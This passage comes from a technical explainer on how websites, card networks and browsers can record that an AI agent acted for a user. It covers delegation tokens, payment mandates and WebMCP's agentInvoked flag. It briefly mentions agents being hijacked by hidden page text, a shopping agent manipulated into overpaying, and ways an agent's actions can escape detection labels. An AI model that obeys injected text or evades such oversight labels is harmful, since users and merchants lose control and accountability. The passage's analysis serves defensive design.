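Alice's agent may not do all the work itself. Suppose it hires a specialist, fares.example, to find and reserve the cheapest seat. RFC 8693 lets a token record this by placing one actor inside another:

```
{
  "sub": "user-48213",
  "act": {
    "sub": "https://fares.example",
    "act": { "sub": "https://agent.example" }
  }
}
```

The outer actor, fares.example, is making the call, and the inner actor, agent.example, brought it in. Under the standard, the API must base access decisions only on the user and the current actor, and treat earlier actors as information. So the rail company can log that agent.example was involved, but the standard doesn't provide for a rule such as "only accept subagents hired by operators we trust".

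Whether the company gets even this record depends on how fares.example obtained its access:

| How fares.example gets in | User the rail company sees | Agent it sees | Missing from the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchanges tokens at login.rail.example | Alice | fares.example, after agent.example | Which running copy of each acted |
| Reuses agent.example's bearer token | Alice | agent.example | fares.example |
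| Uses its own company account | None | fares.example | Alice and agent.example |
| Uses Alice's logged-in browser session | Alice | None | Both agents |

The password manager company 1Password treats the third case as a complete failure of delegation, because an action logged under a shared account can't be traced to a person. The second case is probably the most tempting for developers, since it takes no extra work. A key-bound token prevents it unless agent.example also hands over its private key.

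A site could forbid subagents. *Blocking Delegation is an Anti-pattern* (Karp, 2026) opposes that approach, and the table suggests one reason. If agent.example can't give fares.example a token of its own, it can still lend fares.example its own token or make the calls on fares.example's instructions. Either way, the rail company knows less about which agents are involved.

It is better to pass on less authority at each step. To compare prices, fares.example needs permission to search but not to buy, and agent.example can request a token with just that scope when it makes the exchange. This requires a request to the authorisation server for every subagent. Some token designs avoid that request by letting the holder add restrictions that nobody further down the chain can remove, but every API would have to be able to interpret the restrictions.

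Even a perfect chain of tokens doesn't record the information agents pass to each other. Suppose the subagent fares.example, which only searches, reports that the 9:30 train arrives at 11:50 when it arrives at 12:50. Alice's agent relies on this and buys the ticket. The rail company's record then shows agent.example making a purchase within its authority, and the token doesn't identify the subagent whose error made Alice late.

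### The AUDIT session

The IETF took up this kind of record at its San Francisco meeting in November 2026, in a session called AUDIT. The session was a "birds of a feather" meeting, which the IETF uses to gauge interest before deciding whether to form a working group. Its rules barred presentations of particular solutions, so the agenda contains no proposed list of fields to record. The agenda allots 15 of the 90 minutes to three use cases: agents that serve end users, agents that set up cloud services for companies, and the auditing of audio and text context. Rosenberg, of the second AAuth draft, was scheduled to present the first use case.

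The agenda also separates logging from auditing. The rail company can log whatever it likes for its own use, and nobody else has to rely on those logs. An audit record has to be credible to parties that don't trust each other. In a dispute over who should refund Alice, for example, her operator, fares.example and the rail company would each have a reason to favour its own log. The agenda lists related efforts, including SCITT, an IETF group working on tamper-evident public records of signed statements, and VCON, which is developing a standard format for recorded conversations.

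The message in which fares.example gave the wrong arrival time would be the useful evidence for the missed appointment in Edinburgh. A record that kept such messages could also contain whatever Alice had told her agent about why she was travelling. The agenda schedules ten minutes for architecture, privacy and scope together, then half an hour of open discussion on a draft charter.

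## Payments: marking a purchase as made by an agent

Even if the rail company can check exactly what Alice allowed, her bank still has to approve the £52 payment. The bank never receives the HTTP request, its signature or the delegation token, so a label can reach the bank only as part of the payment.

### What the bank learns when Alice pays

In an ordinary online card payment, the payment processor's request for approval passes through the rail company's own bank, called the acquirer, and the card network to Alice's bank, called the issuer. Each of them knows something different about the purchase:

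| Party | What it normally sees |
|---|---|
| Rail company (the merchant) | The ticket, Alice's rail account, her IP address and browser headers, and her card number or a token that stands in for it |
| Card network | The card number or token, the amount, the merchant and some codes that describe the payment |
| Alice's bank (the issuer) | The same message and her spending history, plus details of her device if it checks that she is the one paying |

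One of the codes describes who started the payment. Mastercard's *AN 5524 Cardholder Initiated Transaction and Merchant Initiated Transaction Indicators* (2025) requires acquirers to mark online card payments as started by either the cardholder or the merchant, as with a monthly subscription charge. An agent's purchase fits neither description well, since Alice isn't at the checkout and the rail company isn't collecting money under a standing agreement. Mastercard says elsewhere that card authorisation assumes a person is present or has already authorised the specific payment, whereas Alice has authorised a range of possible payments.

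Device checks can also examine the wrong device. Visa's *Intelligent Commerce Developer Guide* (2025) requires software to send the IP address, browser language, screen size, time zone and User-Agent string before a customer can confirm a stored card with a passkey. If a remote agent's software filled in these fields from its own browser, they would describe a machine in Virginia instead of Alice's phone in York. According to Visa's *From bot to buyer*, agent transactions often match the patterns that older fraud systems are set up to block. Without a label, a bank that declines such a payment can't tell whether it has stopped a thief or Alice's agent.

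An approved payment can still be disputed later. Card disputes often depend on whether the cardholder authorised the transaction, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments*. An agent can make an absurd purchase even when the card and the customer are both genuine. Mastercard cites a viral video in which someone manipulated a shopping agent into agreeing to pay $400 for a loaf of bread.

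### Visa's label on the web request

Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol* (2025) builds on the request signatures of Web Bot Auth. The operator registers its agent with Visa, which publishes the agent's public key in its own directory. When Alice's agent is ready to pay, its requests to the rail company would include a header like this one, with the key's hash and the nonce shortened:

```
Signature-Input: sig2=("@authority" "@path")
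    ;created=1796896860;expires=1796900460
    ;keyid="k7Qx...";alg="Ed25519"
    ;nonce="e8N7...";tag="agent-payer-auth"
```

The `tag` shows what the agent is doing. *Securing agentic commerce* (Lohe and Allen) gives two values, `agent-browser-auth` for looking at products and `agent-payer-auth` for paying. Because the key comes from Visa's directory, the rail company learns that Visa has registered the agent, whereas anyone with a domain can pass an ordinary Web Bot Auth check. The nonce is required, and Cloudflare checks that nobody has used it recently.

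The new tags conflict with the Web Bot Auth draft, which requires every signature to have the tag `web-bot-auth`. Lohe and Allen's article contains the same conflict. Its sample request for browsing a catalogue has the tag `web-bot-auth`, so it would fail the fifth of the article's seven checks. An operator could satisfy both sets of rules by putting two signatures on each request.

With Alice's consent, the agent can also identify her to the rail company by sending her email address, phone number or loyalty number in query parameters, the part of a web address after the question mark. It can also send a Payment Account Reference, which lets the company match her to a card it has on file without seeing the card number. The signature in Lohe and Allen's sample covers only the domain and path, so a machine that decrypts the traffic could replace Alice's loyalty number with someone else's without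 invalidating the signature. Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* mentions further signatures for recognising the consumer and for payment. Those signatures would have to protect these values.

Only the content delivery network and the rail company can read this label, because the header goes no further. Visa handles the card payment in a separate product, Intelligent Commerce. There, the agent records what the customer wants, such as a flight for no more than $350, and shows her the options. Once she chooses, the agent retrieves a token that replaces her card number.

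Alice can confirm a payment with a passkey, which Visa ties to one combination of device and card. This gives her bank good evidence that she was involved. A remote agent can't confirm the payment on its own, because the passkey belongs to her phone.

### Mastercard's label in the card details

Mastercard Agent Pay labels a purchase by replacing the card number with an "agentic token" that can be traced to the agent. *Scaling agentic commerce with trust* (Fourez, 2025) describes how Mastercard verifies and registers an agent before enabling it to pay with these tokens. When a token reaches the network, both Mastercard and the bank can recognise that an agent is paying.

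One form of the token, the Dynamic Token Verification Code, fits into an ordinary card form, so Alice's agent can type it into the rail company's existing checkout page. The company's systems then pass it on as they would any other card details. The company can also have its content delivery network check the agent's request signature, as with Visa's scheme, to find out for itself that an agent is on the page. Neither step requires the company to write new code.

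Merchants that connect their systems more closely can also receive "purchase intent" data, including the basket's contents, the spending limit and how long the instruction is valid. Mastercard has since added Verifiable Intent, a proof of what the user authorised. It is sent with the transaction and is meant to help resolve disputes faster, according to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Unveils Open Standard to Verify AI Agent Transactions*.

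### A £60 limit in Google's Agent Payments Protocol

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 and later donated it to the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys. Its main component is the mandate, a signed record of what a user allowed an agent to buy and on what terms. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that nobody can reliably prevent hidden text on a web page from hijacking an agent. It tells implementers to treat every agent as a potential attacker, so the checks must work even if Alice's agent tries to overspend.

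AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the current specification, divides the information between a checkout mandate for the merchant, which covers what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate for the companies that handle the money. Each begins as an "open" mandate, which contains the user's conditions, and the agent later adds a "closed" one for a specific purchase.

Suppose that at 9:00 on Thursday 10 December, Alice asks for her ticket to Edinburgh and then goes into a meeting. Her agent drafts two open mandates. This is the payment mandate in simplified form:

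```
{
  "vct": "mandate.payment.open.1",
  "constraints": [
    { "type": "payment.amount_range",
      "currency": "GBP", "max": 6000 },
    { "type": "payment.allowed_payees",
      "allowed": [{ "id": "rail", "name": "Rail Example" }] },
    { "type": "payment.reference",
      "conditional_transaction_id": "Fz7Q..." }
  ],
  "cnf": { "jwk": "the agent's public key" },
  "iat": 1796893200,
  "exp": 1796925600
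}
```

The limit is 6,000 pence. The `payment.reference` entry contains a hash of the open checkout mandate, which prevents anyone from using this permission for a different errand. Only the holder of the agent's private key can use the mandate (`cnf`), and it expires at 18:00 the same day (`exp`). AP2 recommends the shortest period that gives the agent time to finish.

"Arrives before noon" is harder to express because the specification defines only two kinds of condition for a checkout mandate: a list of permitted merchants and a list of acceptable items. The agent therefore has to look up the trains first and list the tickets that arrive in time, such as those for the 8:00 and 9:00 departures. Developers can define new conditions, such as a latest arrival time, but a verifier must treat any condition it doesn't recognise as failed.

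Alice reads both mandates on a screen that no AI model controls, such as her phone's wallet, and approves them with her fingerprint. The purchase then produces these signed documents:

| Time | Document | Main contents | Signed with the key of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | Open checkout mandate | The two acceptable tickets, the rail company, the agent's public key | Alice |
| 9:00 | Open payment mandate | Up to £60, payable to the rail company, expires at 18:00 | Alice |
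| 10:01 | Checkout | One ticket for the 9:00 train, £52 | The rail company |
| 10:01 | Closed checkout mandate | A hash of that checkout | The agent |
| 10:01 | Closed payment mandate | £52, the rail company, Alice's card, the same hash | The agent |
| 10:02 | Two receipts | The result, and a hash of the mandate each one answers | The rail company and its payment processor |

The agent sends both payment mandates to the "credential provider", the wallet or other service that holds Alice's card details. If the mandates pass its checks, the provider releases a payment token. The agent then gives the rail company the token and the two checkout mandates. The rail company checks that the ticket is on Alice's list, and its payment processor checks that the token belongs to this checkout.

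Now suppose the price or the time changes:

| Change | Check that fails | Who makes the check |
|---|---|---|
| The fare rises to £65 before the checkout, and the agent signs for £65 | `payment.amount_range`, because 6500 is more than 6000 | The credential provider |
| The agent signs for £52, then the rail company raises the checkout to £58 | The hash in the closed checkout mandate no longer matches the latest checkout | The rail company |
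| Someone changes 5200 to 5800 in the closed payment mandate after the agent signs it | The agent's signature | The credential provider |
| The agent tries to buy at 18:05 | The expiry time | The credential provider and the rail company |

In the first case, every signature is valid and the ticket is on Alice's list. The purchase would pass the rail company's check, because the limit isn't in the checkout mandate. Only the payment side stops it. In the second case, the agent can wait for a rejection receipt and sign again for £58, which is within the limit.

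The specification is unclear about what happens after the £65 attempt, because a credential provider could justify choosing either of two errors. The first, `invalid_mandate`, applies when the mandate doesn't approve the requested action, and it ends the attempt. The second, `unresolved_constraint`, applies when a verifier can't confirm that the purchase meets the conditions, and Alice may then be asked to approve the price herself.

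The documentation is also inconsistent about units. It defines the maximum as a whole number of pence or cents, and its worked example uses 20000 for $200, but a shorter example gives the maximum as `100.50`. Software written from the shorter example could read Alice's 6000 as £6,000.

AP2 is also weaker against repeated purchases, because each £52 ticket would pass the price check. The agent's software must not reuse an open mandate until it receives a rejection, and AP2 calls for ordinary code, rather than the model, to enforce this. But a hijacked agent might get around that code, and the specification allows credential providers, networks and processors to reject overlapping mandates without requiring them to.

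Alice might not want the rail company to know that she would have paid £60, and AP2 doesn't list merchants among the readers of the payment mandate. But the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), which AP2 works alongside, puts the mandate in the field `payment.instruments[*].credential.token`. The agent gives that token to the merchant for its processor, so the rail company could presumably read her £60 limit unless the token is encrypted.

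A closed mandate signed with the agent's key shows that software completed the purchase in Alice's absence. It needn't reveal who operates the software, because AP2 leaves identifying agents to the surrounding shopping protocol. The label also doesn't always reach the bank, since in AP2's description of a purchase the payment message "may" include signals that an agent was present.

### Delegated tokens from OpenAI and Stripe

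The Agentic Commerce Protocol, from OpenAI and the payments company Stripe, relies on a restricted token instead of a chain of mandates. It is the protocol behind Instant Checkout, the feature for buying products inside ChatGPT. Adyen, another payment processor, documents its version, which for Alice's ticket would work like this:

1. The agent platform sends a request to Adyen's `/agentic_commerce/delegate_payment` address.
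2. Adyen returns a token that only the rail company can use.
3. The platform passes the token to the rail company.
4. The rail company includes the token in its own payment request to Adyen, which returns the result.

As first published in September 2025, the protocol also attached an "allowance" to the token, with a maximum amount and an expiry time. The allowance gives Alice much the same protection as the £60 mandate if the platform sets it correctly. However, the processor relies on the platform's account of what she agreed to, whereas a mandate has a signature made with Alice's key that a verifier can check.

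The rail company receives this special token, so it can tell that an agent platform is involved. Whether her bank can tell depends on the card credential behind the token. Mastercard says its agentic tokens can be used in ChatGPT through the protocol. If one is used, the bank would get Mastercard's label.

### Paying with status code 402

A £52 ticket is worth the cost of a card payment, but a single web page priced at one cent isn't. HTTP has long had a status code for this situation, 402, "Payment Required", which went largely unused for decades. The x402 protocol, which the cryptocurrency company Coinbase launched in 2025, gives it a standard meaning. Suppose Alice's agent wants a page of punctuality statistics from a site that charges one cent:

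1. The agent requests the page.
2. The site replies with code 402, the price, the currencies it accepts and the address of its wallet.
3. The agent's wallet software signs a transfer of one cent to that address, usually in a stablecoin, a digital token designed to keep the value of a currency such as the dollar.
4. The agent repeats its request with the signed transfer in a header.
5. The site, or a service working for it, checks the transfer, settles it on a blockchain and sends the page.

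The agent doesn't need an account with the site. The site can verify that whoever controls a certain private key has paid, and it can recognise the same wallet address next time.

The site can learn very little else about the sender from the address. People can also pay from wallets, so the address doesn't even show that software made the payment. An operator might use one wallet for a million users or create a new one for every page. Someone could trace the address to a real name if, for example, an exchange that sold the stablecoins had checked its customer's identity, but the site has no access to that record.

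Cloudflare's pay-per-crawl system uses the same status code but identifies the payer much better. As launched in July 2025, it answers an unpaid request with code 402 and a `crawler-price` header. The crawler can accept the price by repeating the request with `crawler-exact-price`, or avoid the extra round trip by sending `crawler-max-price` in its first request. Cloudflare identifies the crawler by its signature, and later charges the operator's account and pays the site.

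On 4 August 2026, Cloudflare announced wallets for AI agents, with identity as an option. Manic (2026), in *Cloudflare Gives AI Agents Wallets That Pay For What They Access*, notes that paid access isn't new but now extends beyond crawlers to any caller and any resource. Optional identity suits the sale of a single page, because a site that has been paid a cent seldom needs to know who paid it, but a rail company selling a ticket with a railcard discount would still have to ask who the buyer is.

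Other schemes could add what x402 lacks. AP2's developers provide sample code for an agent that pays through x402 while its user is absent, using a mandate to show what the user allowed. Visa has written a card specification for the Machine Payments Protocol, a similar system, and intends it to complement x402. A card payment would bring a bank back into the transaction.

### How well the schemes fit together

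| Scheme | Where the label is | Who can read it | Whether the bank gets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol | `tag` and `keyid` in the `Signature-Input` header | The content delivery network and the merchant | Not from the header |
| Mastercard Agent Pay | The agentic token in the card fields | Mastercard and the bank; the merchant can also check the request signature | Yes |
| AP2 | Mandates signed with the agent's key | The merchant for the checkout; the credential provider, processor and network for the payment | Optional |
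| Agentic Commerce Protocol | The delegated token in the payment request | The merchant and its processor | Depends on the card credential |
| x402 | No agent label, only a wallet address | The site and anyone who reads the blockchain | Usually no card-issuing bank takes part |

Visa and Mastercard both use HTTP message signatures with the same two tags, and American Express plans to build on Web Bot Auth too. A content delivery network can therefore check all three networks' agents with largely the same code. But Visa and Mastercard started with separate key directories, so an operator whose customers hold both kinds of card has to register twice.

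The formats differ in their lower-level details. Lohe and Allen's checks use Ed25519 keys, while the agent keys in AP2's examples use ES256, so an agent that followed both would need two keys. AP2 would write the £52 price of Alice's ticket as `5200` and `GBP`, while the format in an example from Visa's developer guide would give `52.00` and `826`, the numeric code for sterling. Converting one to the other is easy, but every company in the chain has to do it correctly.

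A shared record of permissions would be more useful than shared formats. If Alice cancels her request at 9:30, the open mandates remain valid until 18:00, and a company that checks only the signatures and expiry time won't know that she cancelled. EMVCo, which maintains technical standards for card payments, has proposed a shared service. PYMNTS reports that the service could track the status of each mandate, so the companies involved could check whether a permission is still active.

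Live purchases have shown that a label can reach the bank. In Australia's first Agent Pay transactions, an agent used a Commonwealth Bank debit card to buy cinema tickets from Event Cinemas. Mastercard says the issuer, acquirer and merchant could all see that an agent had made the purchase. The Paypers' *Mastercard completes live agentic payment transactions across Latin America* reports that banks, merchants and the network could also identify the agent in live transactions there, though in controlled environments. Sinead O'Connor of Banamex, one of the banks involved, said in Mastercard's announcement that the test reinforced the need to keep developing issuers' controls.

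Visa reports that European banks have also completed live purchases by agents, using passkeys to authenticate the customers. These purchases were arranged with chosen banks and merchants, so they are weak evidence of how an unprepared bank would treat Alice's agent. It is unclear how many purchases agents now make through any of the schemes.

### Who pays when the agent buys the wrong ticket

AP2 provides evidence and leaves the payment networks to set the rules on who bears a loss. In a dispute, someone has to bring together the two mandates and their receipts and recalculate the hashes that link them. Alice's bank may have the payment mandate but not the checkout mandate, which the agent's software or the rail company has to supply. The specification has no automatic way to request it.

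The evidence is most helpful when a company skipped a check. If Alice's card is charged £65 but the open payment mandate shows a limit of £60, the credential provider should have refused the payment. If the ticket is for a train that wasn't on her list, the rail company should have refused the purchase. In both cases the documents indicate which company broke the protocol's rules, but the card network's rules still determine who refunds her.

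Alice is worse off if the mistake was in the mandate. Suppose her agent misread the timetable and listed a train that arrives at 12:50, and she approved the list without noticing. Every signature is valid and every check passes, so the rail company can prove that she agreed to this ticket. The mandate therefore makes the purchase harder to reverse. She would probably have to seek compensation from the agent's operator, under whatever terms she accepted when she signed up.

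AP2 also lets the operator sign the open mandates on Alice's behalf if the merchant and the payment companies trust the operator. If Alice and the operator then disagree about what she approved, the main evidence is a document the operator itself signed.

According to Visa's guide, payments confirmed with its passkey service are eligible for a "liability shift", which in card payments generally moves the cost of fraud from the merchant to the issuing bank. That covers a thief using Alice's card, but it doesn't obviously cover a mistake by her own agent, such as choosing the wrong train.

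European payment rules require strong customer authentication for many online payments, and according to AP2's glossary, this authentication must be linked to details such as the amount and the payee. The mandate Alice approved at 9:00 fixed the payee but only capped the amount at £60, so a bank could reasonably ask her to confirm the £52 as well. That would interrupt her meeting and defeat much of the purpose of sending an agent.

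With x402, the buyer usually has no card issuer to appeal to. If an agent pays a cent for punctuality statistics and they turn out to be for the wrong line, the cent is lost unless the site chooses to refund it. The loss hardly matters for one page, but an agent that makes the same mistake 100,000 times has spent $1,000.

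## Browser actions: marking clicks, keystrokes and form submissions

No web standard marks an individual cursor movement, click or keystroke as an agent's. Browsers provide coarser signals, which show whether a script created an event, whether automation software controls the browser and, in a trial that started in 2026, whether an agent filled in a form. These signals matter most for local agents, whose HTTP requests look like the user's own.

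### What the page receives

When Alice clicks "Buy" herself, her operating system reports the mouse press to the browser. The browser creates an event object and passes it to any script on the page that has asked for clicks on that button. In shortened form:

```
type:        "click"
target:      the "Buy" button
clientX:     412
clientY:     655
pointerType: "mouse"
timeStamp:   48211.4
isTrusted:   true
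```

The coordinates are in pixels, and the time is in milliseconds since the page began to load. No field identifies the person or program behind the click.

If the button belongs to a form, the browser next creates a `submit` event, then sends an HTTP request with the form's contents. Otherwise, the rail company's server receives a record of the click only if a script on the page sends one.

The browser sets an event's `isTrusted` property to true if the browser created the event and to false if a script did. A script can't change the value on an existing event. Despite its name, the property doesn't show whether a human was involved.

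### Four ways for an agent to click

InfoQ's *WebMCP Standard Proposal for Agentic Web Actuation Now Available in Chrome* describes how an agent without help from the site may download the page's code, analyse screenshots and work out the coordinates for a simulated click. The click can reach the page by several routes. The last column below shows `navigator.webdriver`, a property that browsers set to true under some kinds of automation.

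| Route | How it works | `isTrusted` on the click | `navigator.webdriver` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page script | Code inside the page calls the button's `click()` function | False | Usually false |
| Browser automation interface | Software outside the browser tells it to click at a certain point | True | True if the browser started in automation mode, otherwise often false |
| Extension | An add-on runs a script in the page, or uses the browser's debugging interface | False with a script, true with the debugging interface | Usually false |
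| Operating-system mouse control | Software moves the computer's own cursor and presses the button | True | False |

When an agent controls the mouse through the operating system, the browser gets the same kind of report as it would from a physical mouse. If Alice's agent works this way on her laptop, its click and hers can have identical values in every field except the time and the coordinates.

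`isTrusted` can also be false for an action a person requested. Some password managers are extensions that fill in login fields with a script, so the page receives untrusted events even though Alice asked for her password. Conversely, if Alice presses Enter in a text field, the browser creates a click on the form's button and marks it as trusted, even though she didn't click.

When a script calls `click()` on a form's "Buy" button, the click event's `isTrusted` property is false. But the browser creates the `submit` event that follows, so `isTrusted` is true for that event. A website that checked only the `submit` event would miss the script.

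Rejecting untrusted clicks would stop the simplest scripts and some tools that customers rely on, but not agents that use an automation interface or the system cursor.

### What navigator.webdriver adds

WebDriver is a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standard for controlling a browser from other software. Developers use it mainly to test websites. A browser under WebDriver control has to set `navigator.webdriver` to true, and any script on the page can read the property.

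The property describes the whole browser, not one action. If Alice takes over an automated browser window to type her card number, the property stays true while she types. It would also be true during the rail company's own nightly tests, which involve no AI model.

A false value is weak evidence that Alice is at the keyboard. An agent that runs as an extension or moves the system cursor normally leaves the property false, and software that attaches to a running browser can too. Whoever controls the browser can also hide a value of true by running a script that replaces the property before the page's code reads it. The check is still easy to run, and it detects automation that nobody has tried to hide.

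### The 2017 proposal for an automation header

A script can read `navigator.webdriver` only after the server has answered the first request and the page has arrived. A header would reach the server sooner. Shekyan (2017), in *Proposal to advertise UA automation*, suggested that automated browsers add such a header to the requests that open pages. The site could then leave out advertisements, point the visitor to an API, or treat the visitor as having failed a CAPTCHA, a test meant to separate people from bots.

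Most replies in the forum thread Shekyan opened the next day were critical. A participant called Garbee pointed out that if sending the header removed advertisements, people would install an extension that added it to their ordinary browsing, so that they passed as machines. Garbee also warned that some tools that run a browser without a window might serve disabled people, so a site that sent every such visitor to an API would harm users its operators hadn't considered.

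Mark Nottingham, then at Akamai, said that a site sending different pages to automated browsers would have to signal this to every cache along the way, or a person might get a stored copy meant for bots. He also doubted that many automated browsers would send the header, since they are usually meant to get what an ordinary browser gets. Yoav Weiss asked what would stop the developers of automated browsers from removing it.

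One of WebDriver's authors thought adding a header to every request was a heavy solution because automation tools would need deeper access to the browser's networking code. The tools mostly simulate "trusted click events" and typing, and the browser makes the requests. The author pointed to `navigator.webdriver` as the existing solution, though no stable version of Chrome, Firefox or Safari had it yet.

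Shekyan agreed that third parties whose files appear on a page shouldn't learn about the automation, which was a reason to restrict the header to requests that open pages. People could already hide or fake the properties that revealed automation, so the header would create no new opportunities for forgery, and a site should treat it as one piece of evidence among several. The discussion stopped on 25 January without agreement on a convincing use, and no such header became a standard.

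### WebMCP and forms that an agent can call

WebMCP is a proposed browser feature that gives agents a reason to identify themselves. A page lists actions that an agent can call directly, and the page can detect when one of them has run. *AI agents and the web* (Brosset, 2025) introduced it as a joint proposal from the Microsoft Edge and Google Chrome teams. WebMCP takes its name and its idea of a "tool" from the Model Context Protocol, but its calls stay inside the browser, where the user is already logged in.

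A site can declare a tool in JavaScript, by registering a function with a name, a description and a list of inputs. It can also add attributes to an ordinary HTML form. The rail company's booking form might look like this:

```
<form toolname="bookTicket"
      tooldescription="Book train tickets for one date"
      action="/bookings">
  <input name="from">
  <input name="to">
  <input name="date" type="date">
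  <input name="tickets" type="number">
  <button>Book</button>
</form>
```

Klepper and Beaufort (2026), in *Declarative API*, Chrome's documentation for the form version, describe what happens when an agent uses such a form:

1. The browser converts the form into a structured description, with each field as an input, which the agent can read.
2. The agent calls `bookTicket` and supplies the values.
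3. The browser brings the form into focus and fills in the fields while Alice watches. Chrome draws a dashed outline around the form, so she gets a label too.
4. The page receives a `toolactivated` event containing the tool's name.
5. Alice presses "Book". If the site has added the attribute `toolautosubmit`, the browser submits the form without her.
6. The `submit` event arrives with a new property, `agentInvoked`, set to true.

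Klepper and Beaufort present the property as a way for a site to adapt to agents. For example, the page can return a description of a form error to the model instead of only showing a red message.

A JavaScript tool doesn't need the `agentInvoked` property, because its function normally runs only when called through WebMCP and can record that itself. Site developers seem to strongly prefer JavaScript tools to form tools. Dominic Farolino of Google, one of the specification's editors, reported that pages in Chrome's trial had registered JavaScript tools about 172 million times and form tools about 20,000 times. His comment is recorded in W3C TAG's *Incubation* (2026), the review file of the W3C's Technical Architecture Group. Minutes of a call shortly before give a much higher number for form tools, so the ratio is uncertain, and registrations don't measure how many sites offer tools or how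 often the tools are used. Even so, `agentInvoked` probably covers a small part of WebMCP's use.

### What agentInvoked leaves out

Doug Parker, who works on Google's web framework Angular, expected the `agentInvoked` property to mean that an agent had submitted the form. In *Early Feedback from the Angular Team*, Parker (2026) reported in March that it was also true without `toolautosubmit`, when the agent only fills in the fields and a person has to press the button. François Beaufort of Google replied that this was intended, because the property shows whether the browser's agent filled in the form. Parker suggested `agentPopulated` or `agentParticipated` as clearer names. Beaufort liked both, but Chrome's documentation still had the old name in late September.

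The property is a single true or false value for the whole form, so it doesn't show which fields the agent filled in, which operator runs the agent or what Alice allowed. Sites have already asked for the operator's name. In W3C's *WebML CG Teleconference* (2026), the minutes of an August meeting, Yoav Weiss said developers need to know which agents their customers use so they can test with them. Weiss, who had questioned Shekyan's header nine years earlier, thought this might require something like a User-Agent string for agents. Farolino preferred a general way for agents to report how a task went, separate from WebMCP.

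A WebMCP call also doesn't prove that a model made it. Farolino told the Technical Architecture Group that developer software could make the browser call a tool, and that the API can't verify whether a human is in control. Google (2026) says WebMCP is designed mainly for a local browser with a person involved, but acknowledges that tools may also run in a browser without a window.

An agent can avoid the label by using the page as Alice does. Microsoft's *Expose site actions to AI agents with WebMCP* (2026) states that the feature doesn't prevent an agent from operating the site's other controls. If Alice's agent types into the four fields and clicks "Book" with the system cursor, it makes no tool call and `agentInvoked` stays false.

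Operators have a practical reason to have their agents use a site's labelled tool. Idan Levin, whose company published a benchmark of the two methods, told the Technical Architecture Group that working through the ordinary page took about five to ten times as many tokens and four to five times as long as using the tool. An operator that wants cheap, reliable bookings would therefore use the tool wherever a site offers one, and its agent's actions would be labelled as a result. This reasoning does not apply to an operator that expects worse treatment once the site recognises its agent.

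### Which browsers support it

WebMCP is in an "origin trial" in Chrome. A site registers with Google and receives a token, and Chrome then turns the feature on for that site's visitors for a limited time. In May, Google's tracker for upcoming Chrome features, Chromestatus, listed the trial for versions 149 to 156 and estimated general release in version 157. On 5 November 2026, the unofficial guide *WebMCP* still listed the Chrome trial, along with a trial in Edge, an experiment in Brave and support in ChatGPT's desktop app. Microsoft still described the feature as experimental on 2 December.

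The other two large browser makers have not adopted it:

| Organisation | Position | Main reason or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Google and Microsoft | Support it | Agents need a direct, reliable way to use a page |
| Mozilla, which makes Firefox | Neutral for now | Is discussing changes to the design |
| Apple, which makes Safari | Opposes it | Agents should use the same page as everyone else |
| W3C Technical Architecture Group | No decision yet | Published a list of concerns on 26 October |

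The positions of Mozilla and Apple come from *Getting started with WebMCP* (24 November 2026) by Polypane, which makes a browser for developers. Mozilla's position could soon change. Farolino said in August that Mozilla supported the JavaScript version, and in October that Google was working with Mozilla on changes needed to gain its support.

Apple regards an agent as a kind of assistive technology, like a screen reader. *Improvements to Web for AI Should Benefit All Users* (Grigsby, 2026) quotes the Safari team as saying that if a page is hard for an agent to use, its HTML has a gap, and closing that gap would help people too. The blog post *WebMCP's open question, answered from accessibility* (2026) points out that a sample shopping tool in the WebMCP specification adds an item to the basket by calling the site's server directly. Agents using such a tool will succeed even if the page's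 own "Add to basket" button doesn't work with a screen reader, so the site's developers may never notice the fault.

This is a good argument about accessibility, but Apple's approach would give a site less information about agents. An agent that used the ordinary controls on a page with better HTML would trigger no tool call, so the rail company would again have to rely on `isTrusted` and guesswork. Apple's approach would need a separate label.

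Some members of the Technical Architecture Group want Google and Microsoft to work out the form version fully before releasing the JavaScript one. That order would suit labelling, because `agentInvoked` belongs to the form version. But *WebMCP* reports that the specification so far defines only JavaScript tools, so the property's definition currently comes from Chrome's documentation. The specification is a draft from the W3C Web Machine Learning Community Group's *WebMCP* project. According to its status note, it is neither a W3C standard nor on the path to becoming one, though the W3C has discussed moving the work to a group that can produce standards.

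### A mixed session

A person and an agent can both edit the same form. Suppose the rail company has declared `bookTicket` without `toolautosubmit`. Alice's agent fills in the form but enters Saturday 12 December. Alice changes the date to Friday 11 December and tells the agent to go ahead.

Klepper and Beaufort give only two ways to submit the form: the user presses the button, or `toolautosubmit` submits it automatically. The agent therefore has to click "Book" through the ordinary interface. On a site that allowed automatic submission, it could instead call the tool again, but the browser would then refill the fields, putting Saturday back unless the agent had read Alice's correction.

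| Time | What happens | Events on the page |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00:05 | The agent calls `bookTicket` with four values | `input` and `change` events for the fields, then `toolactivated` |
| 10:00:22 | Alice changes the date | `input` and `change` events for the date |
| 10:00:40 | The agent clicks "Book" | `click`, with `isTrusted` true, then `submit`, with `agentInvoked` presumably true |

The page gets the field events at 10:00:05 because of Parker's feedback. The version of Chrome that Parker tested filled in forms without creating these events, so forms built with Angular ignored the agent's values. Beaufort reported that Chrome 148 had corrected this.

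The final `submit` event contains nothing about Alice's correction. The same property can give the same value for quite different sessions, and different values for similar ones:

| Who fills in the form | Who changes the date | Who submits | `agentInvoked` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent, through the tool | Nobody | Browser, through `toolautosubmit` | True |
| Agent, through the tool | Alice | Alice | True |
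| Agent, through the tool | Alice | Agent, with an ordinary click | Presumably true |
| Agent, by typing into the page | Nobody | Agent, with an ordinary click | False |

The label is true in the second row, even though Alice checks the booking and presses the button herself, and false in the last row, where she does nothing.

If Alice had changed a correct date to a wrong one, she could claim in a later dispute that her agent had chosen the wrong date. A record of `agentInvoked: true` would seem to support her.

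The rail company could keep a better record by writing code that saves the form's values when `toolactivated` arrives, compares them with the values at submission and notes that the date changed in between. This would show that the tool call hadn't supplied the final date, but it wouldn't prove that Alice had, because an agent can also type into an ordinary field. The company would also need to test the order of events, since Parker's demonstration in March produced `toolactivated` after `submit`.

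### Labelling every event, each form or the whole session

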